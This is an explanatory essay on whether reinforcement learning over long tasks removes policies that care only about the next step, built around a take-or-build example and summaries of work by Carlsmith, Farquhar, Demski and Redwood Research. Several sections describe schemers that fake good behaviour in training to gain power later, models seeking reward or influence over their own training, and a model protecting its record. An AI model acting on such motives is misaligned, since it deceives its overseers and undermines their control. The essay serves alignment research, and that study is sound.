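# Does Reinforcement Learning on Long Tasks Remove Policies That Care Only About the Next Step?

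## How reinforcement learning credits each step, and what a short-sighted policy is

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training computer programs by trial and reward. The program acts, the environment returns a number that scores the result, and the training procedure adjusts the program to make high-scoring actions more likely. On tasks with many steps, most of these methods credit early actions for rewards that arrive later. It is not obvious whether this removes programs that care only about the next step, because such a program can still do well over a long task if the number it maximises at each step estimates all the reward that will follow.

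Suppose a builder hires two carpenters to work on a house. The first cares only about having cash in hand at the end of the day, and leaves for odd jobs whenever they pay more than laying foundations. The second cares only about the foreman's mark for the day's work, which is based on how much that work will help to finish the house. The second carpenter therefore lays good foundations without caring whether anybody ever lives there. A builder who judges carpenters by finished houses will soon fire the first, but it is much less clear that the builder would ever fire the second.

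The literature on this question often uses words like "care" and "want" as shorthand. In this sense, a program cares about a quantity if its choices follow that quantity when circumstances change. The words don't imply that the program has feelings.

### States, actions and returns

During training, a program goes through a series of states. A state s is the situation the program must respond to, such as the position on a chess board or the text of a conversation so far. The program chooses an action a, and the environment returns a reward r, which is a single number, and a new state. The program's policy π is the rule it uses to choose actions, and π(a|s) is the probability that it chooses action a in state s. In a neural network, this probability depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, the parameters θ, and training consists of changing them.

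Each action is one step, but what counts as an action depends partly on convention. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of reinforcement learning for language models, describes two common conventions. When a model writes a single long solution to a mathematics problem, each token (a word or part of one) is an action, and the state is the prompt plus the text so far. When a model works as an agent, browsing the web or running code, its whole response in one turn is an action, and the environment replies before the next turn. Single solutions run from about 500 tokens to more than 30,000. Agents typically take 10 to 100 turns or more, and in one software-engineering set-up they averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens.

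*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on deliberately short-sighted training, uses steps that can be much longer than a token. A step ends when the policy receives a reward or a response from the environment that it could take into account. A 20,000-token solution with one grade at the end is a single step by this definition, but 20,000 steps under the token-level convention. A policy that looks only one step ahead may therefore look ahead by one token or by the whole solution, depending on the definition.

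An episode is a run of steps whose rewards the training procedure pools when it updates the policy: one game of chess, say, or one attempt at a programming task. The return from step t is the sum of the rewards from that step to the end of the episode:

G_t = r_t + γr_(t+1) + γ²r_(t+2) + ...

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. In an episode with rewards of 0, 0 and 10, the return from the first step is 10 at γ = 1, 8.1 at γ = 0.9, and 0 at γ = 0, because then only the immediate reward counts. Textbooks call an agent with γ = 0 "myopic".

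The same sum can be written as G_t = r_t + γG_(t+1), which is the current reward plus the discounted return from the next state. So a good estimate of the next state's return can take the place of all the later rewards.

### Two rules for passing credit back

If a program makes its decisive move at step 12 and the reward comes at step 32, training has to connect the two. *The Credit Assignment Problem*, an essay on how systems learn to act, defines credit assignment as the problem of turning feedback into improvements in strategy. A company whose profits fall faces the same problem. Its managers can't tell from the profit figure alone whom to fire, and they do better with some understanding of whether sales or production costs are to blame.

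Policy gradient methods manage without any such understanding. They credit each action with all the reward that came after it, deserved or not. The simplest of them, REINFORCE, changes the parameters after an episode by this rule:

θ ← θ + α · G_t · ∇log π(a_t|s_t)

The last factor is the direction to move the parameters to make action a_t more likely in state s_t, and α is a small number that sets the size of the move. A high return therefore makes the action much more likely, a low positive return makes it slightly more likely, and a negative return makes it less likely. *The Credit Assignment Problem* compares this to a board that gives its chief executive a fixed fraction of the quarter's profit even though it cannot tell whether the executive earned it. Some of these bonuses will reward bad decisions. Such errors cancel out over many quarters, so the incentive is right on average, but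 the learning is noisy.

To reduce the noise, trainers usually subtract a baseline from the return, such as the average return from that state. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training language models from human ratings, calls the remainder the advantage. A positive advantage means the return was higher than usual. Subtracting a baseline does not change the average update, as long as the baseline does not depend on the action.

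Actor-critic methods shorten the wait. They train a second estimator, the critic, to predict the return from each state, written V(s), and they use its predictions to grade the policy, which in this setting goes by the name of actor. In the one-step version the grade replaces the observed return:

θ ← θ + α · [r_t + γV(s_(t+1)) − V(s_t)] · ∇log π(a_t|s_t)

The bracket compares the critic's forecast before the action, V(s_t), with the total of the reward received and the critic's prediction for the next state. If that total is higher than V(s_t), the action turned out better than expected. This grade is available as soon as the next state is, even if the real payoff comes much later.

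The grade's reliability depends on the critic. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that if the value function is exact, the bracket equals the action's true advantage on average. A learned critic is never exact, and its errors pass into the update. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a tutorial, describes the choice between the two rules as a trade of variance for bias, because observed returns are right on average but vary widely, while a critic's grades vary less but may be wrong on average.

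### The take-or-build task

A task with one choice can illustrate both rules. At step 1 the policy can "take", which gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, or "build", which gives no reward and leads to step 2. Step 2 offers no choice. The building succeeds with probability q and gives a reward of 3; otherwise the reward is 0. Without discounting, building has an expected reward of 3q, so it beats taking when q is above one third.

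Let p be the policy's current probability of building, and let one adjustable number h set the odds, so that raising h makes building more likely (in the usual logistic form, p = 1/(1 + e^(−h))). A policy gradient update after a "build" episode moves h up by (1 − p) times the return. An update after a "take" episode moves it down by p times the return, which is always 1. Weighting each by how often it happens gives the average push on h, leaving out the constant α:

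p(1 − p)(3γq − 1)

The sign depends only on the last bracket. With q = 0.6 and γ = 1, the bracket is 0.8, and training pushes towards building. At γ = 0.5 it is −0.1, and training pushes weakly towards taking, because discounting halves the value of the larger, later reward. At γ = 0 it is −1 for any q, because even a guaranteed reward of 3 at step 2 would count for nothing. If the policy never builds, the factor p(1 − p) is zero and so is the push, because there are no episodes in which building is rewarded.

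With an accurate critic, the actor-critic rule gives the same average push on h as REINFORCE, but the push varies less between episodes. Suppose q = 0.6, there is no discounting, and the policy so far builds half the time. The critic values step 2 at 1.8 and step 1 at 1.4, the average of 1 and 1.8. Building then gets a grade of 0 + 1.8 − 1.4 = +0.4, and taking gets 1 − 1.4 = −0.4. The average push on h is 0.2, exactly what the formula above gives for observed returns. Under REINFORCE, four in ten "build" episodes end with a return of zero and leave h unchanged, whereas the critic's grade for building is +0.4 whether or not the building later collapses.

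Suppose the critic underestimates step 2, valuing it at 0.8. Its value for step 1 becomes 0.9, so building gets a credit of −0.1 and taking gets +0.1. The actor learns to take, even though building is still worth nearly twice as much. A critic that keeps learning from what happens at step 2 will eventually correct its estimate, but only if the actor still builds often enough to reach that step.

### Two policies that look no further than the present step

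An immediate-reward policy maximises only the reward at the current step. In the take-or-build task it always takes, whatever the value of q, because taking gives an immediate reward of 1 and building gives 0. Such a policy is short-sighted in the ordinary sense, like the carpenter who chases cash.

A forecast-maximising policy also maximises only the present action's score, but that score is an estimate of what the action will lead to. The estimate may come from a critic, a human overseer or a calculation inside the policy. If q̂ is the estimated chance of success, the score is 1 for taking and 3q̂ for building, so the policy builds whenever q̂ is above one third.

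A useful comparison for both is an ordinary far-sighted policy, which maximises the return it expects on the episode.

| Policy | What it maximises at step 1 | Take | Build | When it builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate-reward | The reward paid at step 1 | 1 | 0 | Never |
| Forecast-maximising | The score of the present action | 1 | 3q̂ | When q̂ is above 1/3 |
| Return-maximising | The return it expects on the episode | 1 | 3q, by its own belief about q | When it believes q is above 1/3 |

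The last two rows describe the same behaviour as long as the estimates are good. They differ when the policy has information that the source of the score lacks. Suppose an overseer puts the chance of success at 0.8, but the policy has seen that the ground is unsound and that the true chance is 0.1. The forecast-maximising policy still builds, because building scores 2.4. The return-maximising policy expects 0.3 from building, so it takes. If the score is the policy's own best estimate of the return, this difference cannot arise, and it is debatable whether the two policies differ in anything but description.

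Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* uses the term "return-on-the-action seeker" for a policy closely related to the forecast-maximising policy. It cares only about how strongly training reinforces its current action.

### Myopic training and myopic cognition

So far "short-sighted" has described policies, but it can also describe a training procedure, and confusing the two has caused a lot of trouble.

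Training is myopic if it updates each action only on the feedback for that action, which amounts to setting γ = 0. Farquhar and colleagues write the contrast as a difference in what the optimal policy would maximise. Under ordinary training it is the immediate reward plus the expected value of the state that follows. Under myopic training it is the immediate reward alone. They then add a second term to the immediate reward, which they call non-myopic approval: an overseer's judgement of how much the action has improved the prospects for the rest of the task. The policy that results from their method maximises

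r^I(s, a) + r^A(s, a)

where r^I is the ordinary reward for the step and r^A is the approval. In the take-or-build task, an overseer who thinks that building has a 60 per cent chance of success could grant it an approval of 1.8 on the spot. Training with γ = 0 would then favour building, 1.8 against 1, although the payoff at step 2 never enters the update for step 1. Farquhar and colleagues insist on that separation. Their approval may not depend on observing what the action led to, while an ordinary critic learns from precisely such observations.

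Training a model on a forecast of an outcome can have nearly the same effect as training it on the outcome itself. In *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether trained models might fake good behaviour, Carlsmith (2023) imagines a supervisor who sees a model act at time 1, predicts at time 2 how many gold coins the action will have brought in by time 5, and updates the model at time 3. If the predictions were perfect, the supervisor would make the same updates as one who waited for the coins.

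A trained model has myopic cognition if it disregards everything beyond the present step when it chooses. *Open Problems with Myopia*, an essay on whether short-sighted agents would be safe, distinguishes this from myopic training, which it says might produce myopic cognition but is not sufficient for it. The essay also distinguishes reward, which the training environment gives out, from utility, which the agent is internally trying to maximise. The discount factor sets how much later rewards count in training, but it does not by itself determine the trained agent's utility.

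The period over which training credits actions can differ from the period the policy cares about, even when the goal is ordinary. Carlsmith describes a model rewarded for the gold coins it collects within ten minutes. It could learn to want as many coins as possible over all time, and it might score just as well within the ten minutes. Farquhar and colleagues make a milder point about behaviour, which is that language models trained only to predict the next token still write coherent paragraphs. The carpenter who chases marks illustrates the opposite possibility, in which training credits actions for distant rewards but the resulting policy attends only to a score for the present action.

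Behaviour alone is a poor guide to whether a model's cognition is myopic. *Open Problems with Myopia* gives the example of a button that yields a reward of 1 in the current episode and −10 in the next. An agent that doesn't press it appears to care about later episodes, but it might instead have the myopic goal of not pressing the button. At the extreme, the essay points out, any sequence of actions fits some myopic utility function. The authors doubt that the more contrived of these goals would matter in practice, since training has no obvious route to them. It is harder to dismiss a policy that tracks a forecast of the return on these grounds, because actor-critic training computes such a forecast at every step.

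The update rules do not settle the question, because they change the probabilities of actions, and a motive is strengthened only through the actions it produces. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* notes that people have predicted very different motives for powerful AI systems, including an intrinsic pursuit of reward and an almost arbitrary long-term goal. It says these predictions all share the justification that a system with the predicted motive would behave in ways that reinforcement learning favours. In the take-or-build task, a policy that builds for the sake of its score and one that builds for the sake of the 3 at step 2 produce the same episodes, so they receive the same credit.

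### Where a per-step motive fits

Researchers want to know what goals a trained model has because those goals affect how it will behave when circumstances change. In the best-known classification, Carlsmith sorts models that do well in training into four classes. If trainers reward a model for collecting gold coins, a "training saint" wants the gold coins. A "misgeneralized non-training-gamer" wants something that was correlated with gold coins in training, such as gold objects in general, and will collect gold cupcakes instead when they are easier to get. A "reward-on-the-episode seeker" understands the training process and wants high reward on the current episode for its own sake. A "schemer" also aims for high reward, but as a means to gain power later for itself or other AI systems. Carlsmith considers schemers the most dangerous of the four, and estimated a chance of about 25 per cent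 that ordinary training methods would produce one, given a capable model with coherent goals and an understanding of its situation.

The goals in this scheme mostly run for at least an episode, which Carlsmith defines as the period over which training actively punishes a model for not optimising. A forecast-maximising policy does not obviously fit the scheme, because it does not aim for the coins, the reward at the next step, or anything after training. One could stretch the category of reward-on-the-episode seekers to include it, since Carlsmith counts models that aim for any component of the reward process, including the reinforcement of their current behaviour.

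But the stretching hides a difference in what the models would do. A model that wants reward on the episode would accept a poor mark now in exchange for a larger reward two steps later, while a model that wants only the present mark would refuse, unless whoever gives the mark has already included the later reward in it.

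## The view that training over long tasks removes short-sighted policies

In the take-or-build task, the immediate-reward policy earns 1 in every episode, while a policy that always builds earns 1.8 on average when q = 0.6. Training that scores whole episodes will therefore tend to make building more likely, and the same should happen on any long task where taking quick rewards means losing larger ones later. This is the main reason for expecting training to remove short-sighted policies. How widely the argument applies depends on how long after an action training still credits it for rewards, and on features of the tasks and the policy.

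### The stretch of time that counts

Carlsmith gives the most careful version of the argument. Some consequences of a model's actions affect its reward. The training procedure then computes a gradient, the direction of change in the parameters that would raise the reward fastest, and moves the parameters slightly in that direction. The incentivized episode is the period after an action during which the action's consequences can affect the gradient. A model that ignores consequences within this period will choose some actions that reduce its reward, and the updates will make those actions less likely.

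The incentivized episode cannot be longer than the training run. If a run starts on 1 January and finishes on 1 July, no update can have depended on anything that happened more than six months after an action. The incentivized episode may be far shorter than the run.

The dependence has to be causal, so the consequence must happen before the update. Carlsmith deliberately excludes forecasts like the gold-coin supervisor's from the definition. Such a supervisor can therefore push a model towards actions with good results next year, even though the incentivized episode lasts only a day.

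Training does not directly push a model to care about consequences after the incentivized episode ends, and it penalises the model whenever caring about them reduces its reward within the episode. Carlsmith imagines a model that has five minutes to solve a mathematics problem. It spends them writing a letter urging the world to solve the problem within a century, because it calculates that this gives the best chance of an eventual solution. The model gets no reward for the letter, and training makes such letters less likely.

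Developers usually use "episode" more loosely, to mean something like one conversation with a user. Carlsmith calls this the intuitive episode. It often matches the incentivized episode, because developers tend to give the reward at the end of a natural unit and then reset the environment, but it doesn't have to. Suppose that each day an agent can either take a reward of 1 for itself or pass a reward of 10 to the next day's agent, and that the developer calls each day an episode. If training pushes the agent to pass the reward on, the incentivized episode is longer than a day. Drawing on experiments by Krueger and colleagues, Carlsmith thinks that agents trained with plain policy gradient methods learn to take the 1. These methods reinforce the action that earns more reward that day, and give no credit to earlier choices that improved the day's starting point.

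Redwood Research suggests a more practical way to find the episode boundary, by asking which actions share a reward. If a model does some work and then earns a separate reward for checking it, the work and the check belong to different episodes, even within one transcript. Several transcripts can also form a single episode if they share a reward.

Two recent training projects show opposite mismatches between what researchers call an episode and the episode that training incentivizes. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gave a language model up to three attempts at each task and called each attempt an episode. It also credited actions in early attempts with rewards from later ones, multiplied by 0.6 for each attempt of delay. On the puzzle game Minesweeper, the model solved 44.1 per cent of tasks at the first attempt, against 52.0 per cent for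 the best model trained on single attempts. Within three attempts it solved 74.4 per cent, against 55.1. The pattern was the same on an online shopping task. On the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, the model gained on later attempts without doing worse on the first, so this training doesn't always sacrifice first-attempt performance. Where it does, the sacrifice is what we would expect if the incentivized episode covers all three attempts.

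In the other project, the incentivized episode was shorter than the task. Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026), in *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, built a simulation in which a language model buys stock for a produce wholesaler over a 90-day quarter. For reinforcement learning, they started the model from saved games at a point between day 60 and day 85 and let it play to day 89. The natural unit is the quarter, but no update to the model reflected what happened more than about 30 days after one of its own decisions.

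### How hard training pushes

The take-or-build task shows how strong the pressure is and when it reverses. The average push on h, the number that sets the probability p of building, is also the gradient of the expected return:

p(1 − p)(3γq − 1)

For a policy that builds in one episode out of ten, it takes these values:

| Discount factor γ | Chance of success q | Credited value of building | Push on h |
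|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 2.7 | +0.153 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.036 |
| 0 | any | 0 | −0.09 |

Training favours building only when γq exceeds one third. The middle row has no discounting, but training still pushes towards taking because this policy builds so badly that the sure reward is worth more.

The reason is how reinforcement learning defines the value of an action. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) gives the standard definition, which is the return to expect if the agent takes the action and then follows its current policy. The value of building therefore depends on the policy's current skill, even if building might yield more after practice. Carlsmith makes the more general point that gradients reflect only the effect of tiny changes to the current policy. A thorough redesign that would earn much more reward doesn't influence the update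 unless some small step towards it already helps.

However, skill can improve during training. Suppose a second adjustable number sets q in the same way that h sets p. The average push on it is 3pq(1 − q), which contains the factor p because q is trained only when the policy builds. Suppose also that the policy starts with p = 0.1 and q = 0.2, with no discounting and the same small step size for both adjustable numbers. At first the policy gets better at building but builds less often. By the time q reaches one third, p has fallen to about 0.08. The push on h then turns positive, and p and q both rise.

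A worse start makes the dip much deeper. If q starts at 0.05, building falls to about one episode in 800 before q reaches one third. On average the policy still recovers, but a real run could easily end before it does, while the policy is taking almost every time. So training on full returns can make a policy more short-sighted, at least for a while.

Something similar may have happened in *FrameThinker* (2025), which trained a model to answer questions about long videos over several turns. In one experiment, the model received a reward of 0.2 for every turn it took. It stopped reasoning coherently and wrote just enough valid syntax to reach the next turn. The paper attributes this to the reward design, together with the noise and difficult credit assignment of multi-turn training. This isn't a clean example of short-sightedness, because the rewards for later turns also count towards the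 return. But it illustrates how a sure and easy reward can lead a model to neglect a task it does not yet do well.

### Conflict, exploration and reach

The argument requires the policy to be competent at the later steps, and three other conditions must hold. Immediate reward and return must favor different actions somewhere in the training tasks, the policy must sometimes try the far-sighted action, and training must credit that action for the later reward.

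Training over long tasks doesn't penalize a short-sighted policy when the choice with the highest immediate reward also has the highest total reward. Samiei and colleagues describe a fork where going left gives a reward of 10 at once, and going right gives 0, then 50, then −50. An agent with a discount factor (γ) of 0 goes left because it counts only the first reward. An agent with γ = 1 also goes left, because the rewards on the right add up to zero. Only agents with discount factors between roughly 0.3 and 0.7 go right. Training on this fork with γ = 1 would therefore leave an immediate-reward policy unchanged, since it already makes the best choice.

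Realistic tasks do contain such conflicts. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) argue that language models answer vague requests too readily because their training rewards each response by itself. In one example, a user asks for a program to split a text file into words but leaves out important details. A reward for immediate helpfulness favoured a finished program that guessed at those details. A reward based on simulating the next few turns strongly favoured asking the user first. Wu and colleagues trained a model on this second kind of reward and tested it on a separate set of questions. It asked for clarification on 53 per cent of the ambiguous questions, up from 16 per cent for the model they started from. It also asked more often when there was no need, answering 72 per cent of the clear questions directly, down from 90 per cent.

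In early experiments with their wholesale business, Bansal and colleagues optimised daily scores for restocking single items. The scores rose but the 90-day profit fell, because each morning's decisions affected later ones through delivery fees, ageing stock and a shared pool of cash. Training on the 90-day profit would have penalised some of the behaviours that the daily scores rewarded.

Exploration matters because training can reinforce only what the policy does. With q = 0.9 and no discounting, the push towards building is about 90 times weaker when the policy builds in one episode out of a thousand than when it builds in one out of ten. Bansal and colleagues faced this problem too. They ran four continuations from each saved morning and counted a continuation as a success only if it made more profit than an earlier run from the same morning. If all four failed or all four succeeded,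 the update was zero. Only 8 of their 16 groups had mixed results, even after the researchers had added business advice to the model's instructions. That advice helped raise the model's success rate in a preliminary test from 8.3 to 37.5 per cent.

The last requirement is that the delayed reward still counts for enough after discounting. If the reward for building arrives n steps later, building is the better choice only when γⁿq exceeds one third. *ProCredit* (2026) reports that one algorithm for training language-model agents uses γ = 0.95. With that value and q = 0.9, building is better for delays of up to 19 steps, and taking is better from 20 steps on. In an episode of 64 turns, the average in the software-engineering set-up mentioned earlier, a reward of 3 on the last turn adds only about 0.12 to the return at the first. *Learning to Explore* (2026) provides some evidence that discounting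 affects behaviour. As γ was raised from 0.5 to 1.0 in its experiments, the trained agents took more steps to gather information before committing to a decision, and near 1.0 they gathered more than was useful.

These requirements are easy to meet in a toy task but harder to check when training a large model. A developer can look up the discount factor, but may not know how often the tasks make the model choose between a quick reward and a later one, or how often the model tries waiting for the later one.

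### Slack

Even when all the requirements hold, training may not remove every trace of short-sightedness. Carlsmith (2023), in *On “slack” in training (Section 1.5 of “Scheming AIs”)*, uses "slack" to mean the room that training leaves for policies that get less reward than they could. He compares a firm that fires anybody whose profits fall behind with one where staff can drink martinis at lunch and work on pet projects, as long as they make the firm some money now and then. If a policy gets a reward of 1 when its abilities would let it get 1.8, that is a strong reason to think that training will have removed it when slack is low, but a weak reason when slack is high.

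Training can leave some short-sighted behaviour in place, and one reason is that the gradient shrinks as the policy gets close to always building. With q = 0.6 and no discounting, the push towards building is 0.2 when the policy builds half the time but about 0.008 when it builds 99 per cent of the time, so the last lapses disappear slowly. The push is also weak when the two options are worth nearly the same, and it is rare if few training tasks offer the choice.

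Carlsmith has no precise measure of slack and admits that the idea may be misleading. He guesses that reinforcement learning currently leaves more slack than pre-training, the earlier stage in which a language model learns to predict text, and that training for longer on more data would reduce this slack. If so, short-sighted habits from earlier stages could survive a brief period of reinforcement learning even though they lower reward.

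Strict training cannot make up for a narrow range of tasks. In Carlsmith's example, a model that pursues gold in general, rather than coins in particular, still earns full reward when coins are the only gold objects in training. Similarly, a policy that pursues only immediate reward can earn full reward under very strict training if every task rewards good work immediately. Adding tasks where taking the immediate reward lowers the total reward would address this.

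Partial short-sightedness is probably harder to remove than the pure kind. Carlsmith notes that a model with mixed motives can survive heavy training pressure only if it gets about as much reward as a model with a single, well-rewarded motive. But mixed motives reduce reward only when they favor different actions. A model that usually plans ahead, but is drawn to quick rewards of some unusual kind, will lose reward only on tasks that offer them.

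### Longer episodes

Carlsmith thinks training directly pressures a model to care about consequences only until the end of the episode, however long it is. Training on longer tasks extends that period, but doesn't directly push the model to care about the whole future. If episodes last a month, Carlsmith argues, training punishes a model for ignoring what its actions will cause within the month. It doesn't push the model to care about the following month, let alone about distant galaxies in five trillion years, and it penalises the model for giving up any of this month's reward for the sake of either. The same reasoning applies to five-minute episodes.

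Carlsmith nevertheless suspects that longer episodes make goals with no time limit somewhat more likely. A model trained on month-long tasks has had more practice at reasoning about distant consequences and probably predicts them better. If its goals later shift towards the far future, it will already have many of the abilities needed to pursue them. Carlsmith also has a vaguer hunch that a model trained to care about a month or a year will extend its concern indefinitely more readily than one trained to care about five minutes, but admits this is hard to justify.

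It is also unclear what units a model would use if it learned a time limit. The incentivized episode is measured in calendar time, but a model may keep track of tokens, clicks or steps in a simulation. Learning to finish each job within 100 clicks does not teach an assistant to disregard what happens next week. Carlsmith takes this mismatch as a reason to expect more goals that extend past the end of the episode. Developers can also lengthen the episode by accident. Carlsmith warns that if they later change the rewards for finished tasks, they may give a model a reason to protect its record long after the task is over.

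Longer episodes add consequences that the immediate-reward policy ignores and that training can penalize. They do much less to determine what a policy that avoids those penalties cares about.

### From behaviour to motive

Under the conditions above, training makes the network less likely to take the quick reward when building would have earned more reward. It does so by strengthening whatever inside the network made the better action likely. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* uses "motivation" for an internal pattern that favours whichever actions it predicts will lead to some outcome X, and training can strengthen such patterns in this way. In the take-or-build task, X could be the finished building, the total reward for the episode or a high score for the present action.

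The same short-sighted behaviour can have different causes before training. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two. A model may consider later consequences but give them little weight, or it may plan only one step ahead and never consider them. Training could lead the model to build either by increasing the weight it gives to later consequences or by teaching it to plan further ahead.

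In the wholesale experiment, the buyer's behaviour changed much more than the understanding it expressed in its written reasoning. After training, it reversed its commitments to protect customers from shortages an average of 1.0 times per quarter, down from 5.8, in a business it had not seen before. Bansal and colleagues also measured how often the buyer recognised in its written reasoning that empty shelves hide lost sales, which rose only from 84.7 to 85.6 per cent. Profit increased by $1,489, but with a standard error of $1,133, the gain could be due to chance. These figures are consistent with a policy that became steadier without understanding much more, but they cannot show whether its goals changed, because written reasoning is an incomplete record of why a model acts.

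A policy can also stop taking the quick reward without coming to care about later steps. With good estimates, the forecast-maximising policy builds whenever building yields more total reward, so training that has removed the immediate-reward policy could leave the forecast-maximising one in place.

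## The view that step-by-step maximisers of a forecast survive training

The view that forecast-maximising policies survive training rests on a basic result in reinforcement learning. If the forecasts are accurate, choosing the action with the best forecast at every step is also the best way to do the whole task.

### Greedy choices that are optimal in the long run

Computer scientists call a procedure greedy if it picks whatever looks best now, without considering whether the choice will rule out something better later. The immediate-reward policy is greedy and does badly on many long tasks. But *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, explains that a greedy policy can be optimal if it maximises the right quantity at each step.

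That quantity is the optimal action value, q*(s, a), which is the return to expect from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. It obeys the Bellman optimality equation:

q*(s, a) = E[r + γ · max q*(s′, a′)]

Here s′ is the next state, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and E is the average over everything the environment might do. The value of an action is the reward it brings plus the discounted value of the best action available next. That next value includes the value of the action after it, and so on, so a single number covers the whole future. A policy that takes the action with the highest q* at every step is therefore optimal over the whole task. It needs neither lookahead nor a model of the environment, because q* already includes the results of looking ahead.

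One of Sutton and Barto's examples is a grid of 25 cells, with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent moves one cell at a time and loses 1 if it tries to leave the grid. In a special cell A, any move earns 10 and sends the agent back to the bottom row. From the bottom left corner, the agent needs five moves to reach A, and none of them earns anything. An immediate-reward policy would avoid trying to leave the grid but would not favour moves towards A. The optimal values of the cells along the way are 14.4, 16.0, 17.8, 19.8, 22.0 and 24.4, so a policy that always moves to the neighbouring cell with the highest value reaches A in five moves.

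In the take-or-build task with q = 0.6 and no discounting, a policy that is greedy on q* builds and receives the same updates as a far-sighted policy. If this forecast-maximising policy builds in nine episodes out of ten, the average update to h, the number that sets the odds of building, is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.072. The average update is the same for a far-sighted policy that builds equally often and for an immediate-reward policy that builds by accident in one episode out of ten. It reinforces the usual behaviour of the first two policies and corrects that of the immediate-reward policy.

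However, q* measures an action's value under the best possible policy, while training credits the action with its value under the current one. If a policy followed q* while it was still bad at building but could become good at it, it would build, and training would push it towards taking until its building improved. In the take-or-build task, a policy that instead follows an accurate forecast of its own present returns always picks the action that the average update favours.

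Programs can rarely calculate such values exactly. Sutton and Barto estimate that solving the Bellman equation for backgammon, which has about 10²⁰ states, would take thousands of years on computers of the time. In practice, a forecast-maximising policy has to rely on learned estimates, and how much their errors matter depends partly on who produces the estimates.

### Prediction and action as separate jobs

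Abram Demski's *The Credit Assignment Problem* explains why learning systems need such estimates. A weather forecaster who gives rain a 30 per cent chance and then sees rain knows the forecast should have been higher. A builder whose house collapses can't tell from the collapse which decision caused it or whether another design would have stood. Learning to act therefore lacks the direction of improvement that comes with learning to predict, a difference Demski calls the gradient gap.

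In actor-critic training, the critic learns to predict expected value, and the actor learns from those predictions. As Demski puts it, "the expected value solves the credit assignment for us".

So the critic alone connects each action to later rewards, and the actor receives the resulting grade. This helps explain how training on long tasks could produce a policy that attends only to the present grade, but it doesn't show that it does. The grade arrives after the action, so a policy that pursues high grades needs some way to predict them. The actor could instead learn to build because it has come to pursue finished buildings, and the critic would grade it just as highly.

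Demski finds it unsatisfying to have a system choose its actions to maximise utility but its beliefs to maximise accuracy, because this looks to him like two agents instead of one. He conjectures that learning to act always requires some predictive model, and that having such a model always produces some form of myopia. If both were true, no learning method would lead a system to care about all the consequences of its actions. Demski doesn't give this a high probability and calls that part of the essay slightly crazy. He also uses "myopia" to mean more than caring only about the next step.

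He himself discusses at least two cases that count against the conjecture. Policy gradient methods can learn without a critic, although he suspects they work only when the system meets the same situations repeatedly. Evolution doesn't need a critic either, because reproductive success directly measures how well each genome has done. The case for separate jobs is therefore strongest for training that uses a critic, and many current methods for training language models don't use one.

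### What training selects for

Alex Mallen of Redwood Research argued in 2026 that training could produce models that care only about the present action. His argument doesn't require a critic, and it builds on *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, which treats a trained model as a collection of internal patterns that gain influence when training reinforces the actions they produce.

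Suppose a developer trains a coding model with a reward equal to the number of tests its code passes plus a score from an automatic grader. The model's actions affect the tests and the score, which determine the reward, and the reward determines which patterns will have influence when people use the finished model. That influence has consequences in the world. Mallen classifies motives by where their target lies in this chain.

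Fitness-seekers aim for influence on the finished model's behaviour, or for something shortly before it in the causal chain, such as reward. Schemers want that influence as a means to a further goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible in the long run. There are also mixtures of narrower drives, which Mallen calls optimal kludges. For example, a model might try to pass tests when it writes code and to please the grader when it writes prose, and together these drives might earn the full reward.

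All of these can do about equally well in training, so which one emerges depends on more than reward. Mallen calls the other influences implicit priors. Some favour fitness-seekers, which have a single goal that applies everywhere and don't need to reason from a distant goal back to the reward. If a schemer never uses the part of its reasoning that tells it when to stop pursuing reward, that part may gradually disappear, leaving a fitness-seeker. But a huge number of long-term goals would lead to scheming, which is a reason to expect schemers.

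Mixtures of drives are faster, since following a rule of thumb takes less computation than working out what will earn reward. They do worse on a new kind of task for which the model has no suitable drive, even if it can tell what would be rewarded. But if developers use only a handful of reward functions, one drive for each might be enough. Mallen also thinks that current models behave much as they did before reinforcement learning, partly because they never tried many of the tricks that training would have rewarded. A motive that training would favour may therefore never appear.

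### Return on the action

Researchers who write about fitness-seekers usually mean models that want high reward on the whole episode. Mallen points out that policy gradient training reinforces the action at step t in proportion to its return, G_t, rather than the whole episode's reward. In the causal chain, G_t comes between the rewards and the model's later influence.

Suppose an episode gives a reward of 5 at step 2 and 3 at step 8, without discounting. Training credits the action at step 5 with a return of 3. Once we know this return, knowing the episode's total reward of 8 doesn't further help us predict how strongly training will reinforce the action. In causal-graph terms, the return "screens off" the total reward.

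A return-on-the-action seeker wants its present action to have a high return. Since that return determines how strongly the action is reinforced, this motive should do at least as well in training as a desire for high reward on the episode. Training favours the return-on-the-action seeker when the two motives recommend different actions, and can't favour either when they recommend the same ones.

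Mallen describes a model's actions within an episode as allies if the model seeks reward on the episode, because they all serve the same goal. If the model instead seeks return on the action, each action helps later ones only when doing so raises its own return. He calls such an action perfectly selfish.

A policy that seeks the return on its action has to predict that return, because it cannot observe it before acting. If it predicts well and picks the action with the highest predicted return, it is maximising its own forecast. A policy that follows an overseer's forecast has a slightly different target, unless training rewards each action according to that forecast.

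### When the two motives coincide

The simplest case is an episode with one reward at the end and no discounting, which Mallen describes as standard practice for language models. If the final reward is R, the return is R at every step, so a policy that maximises the return of each action separately also maximises the reward for the whole episode. A model trained only in this way could have either aim, and its behaviour in training would be the same.

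The two also coincide when rewards arrive along the way, provided that training uses exact returns. Mallen reserves "reward on the episode" for a single final reward, but the idea extends naturally to the total. Without discounting, the total as seen from step t is

(r_1 + ... + r_(t−1)) + G_t

The action at step t can't change the rewards in the bracket, because they have already arrived, so the action that maximises the total also maximises G_t.

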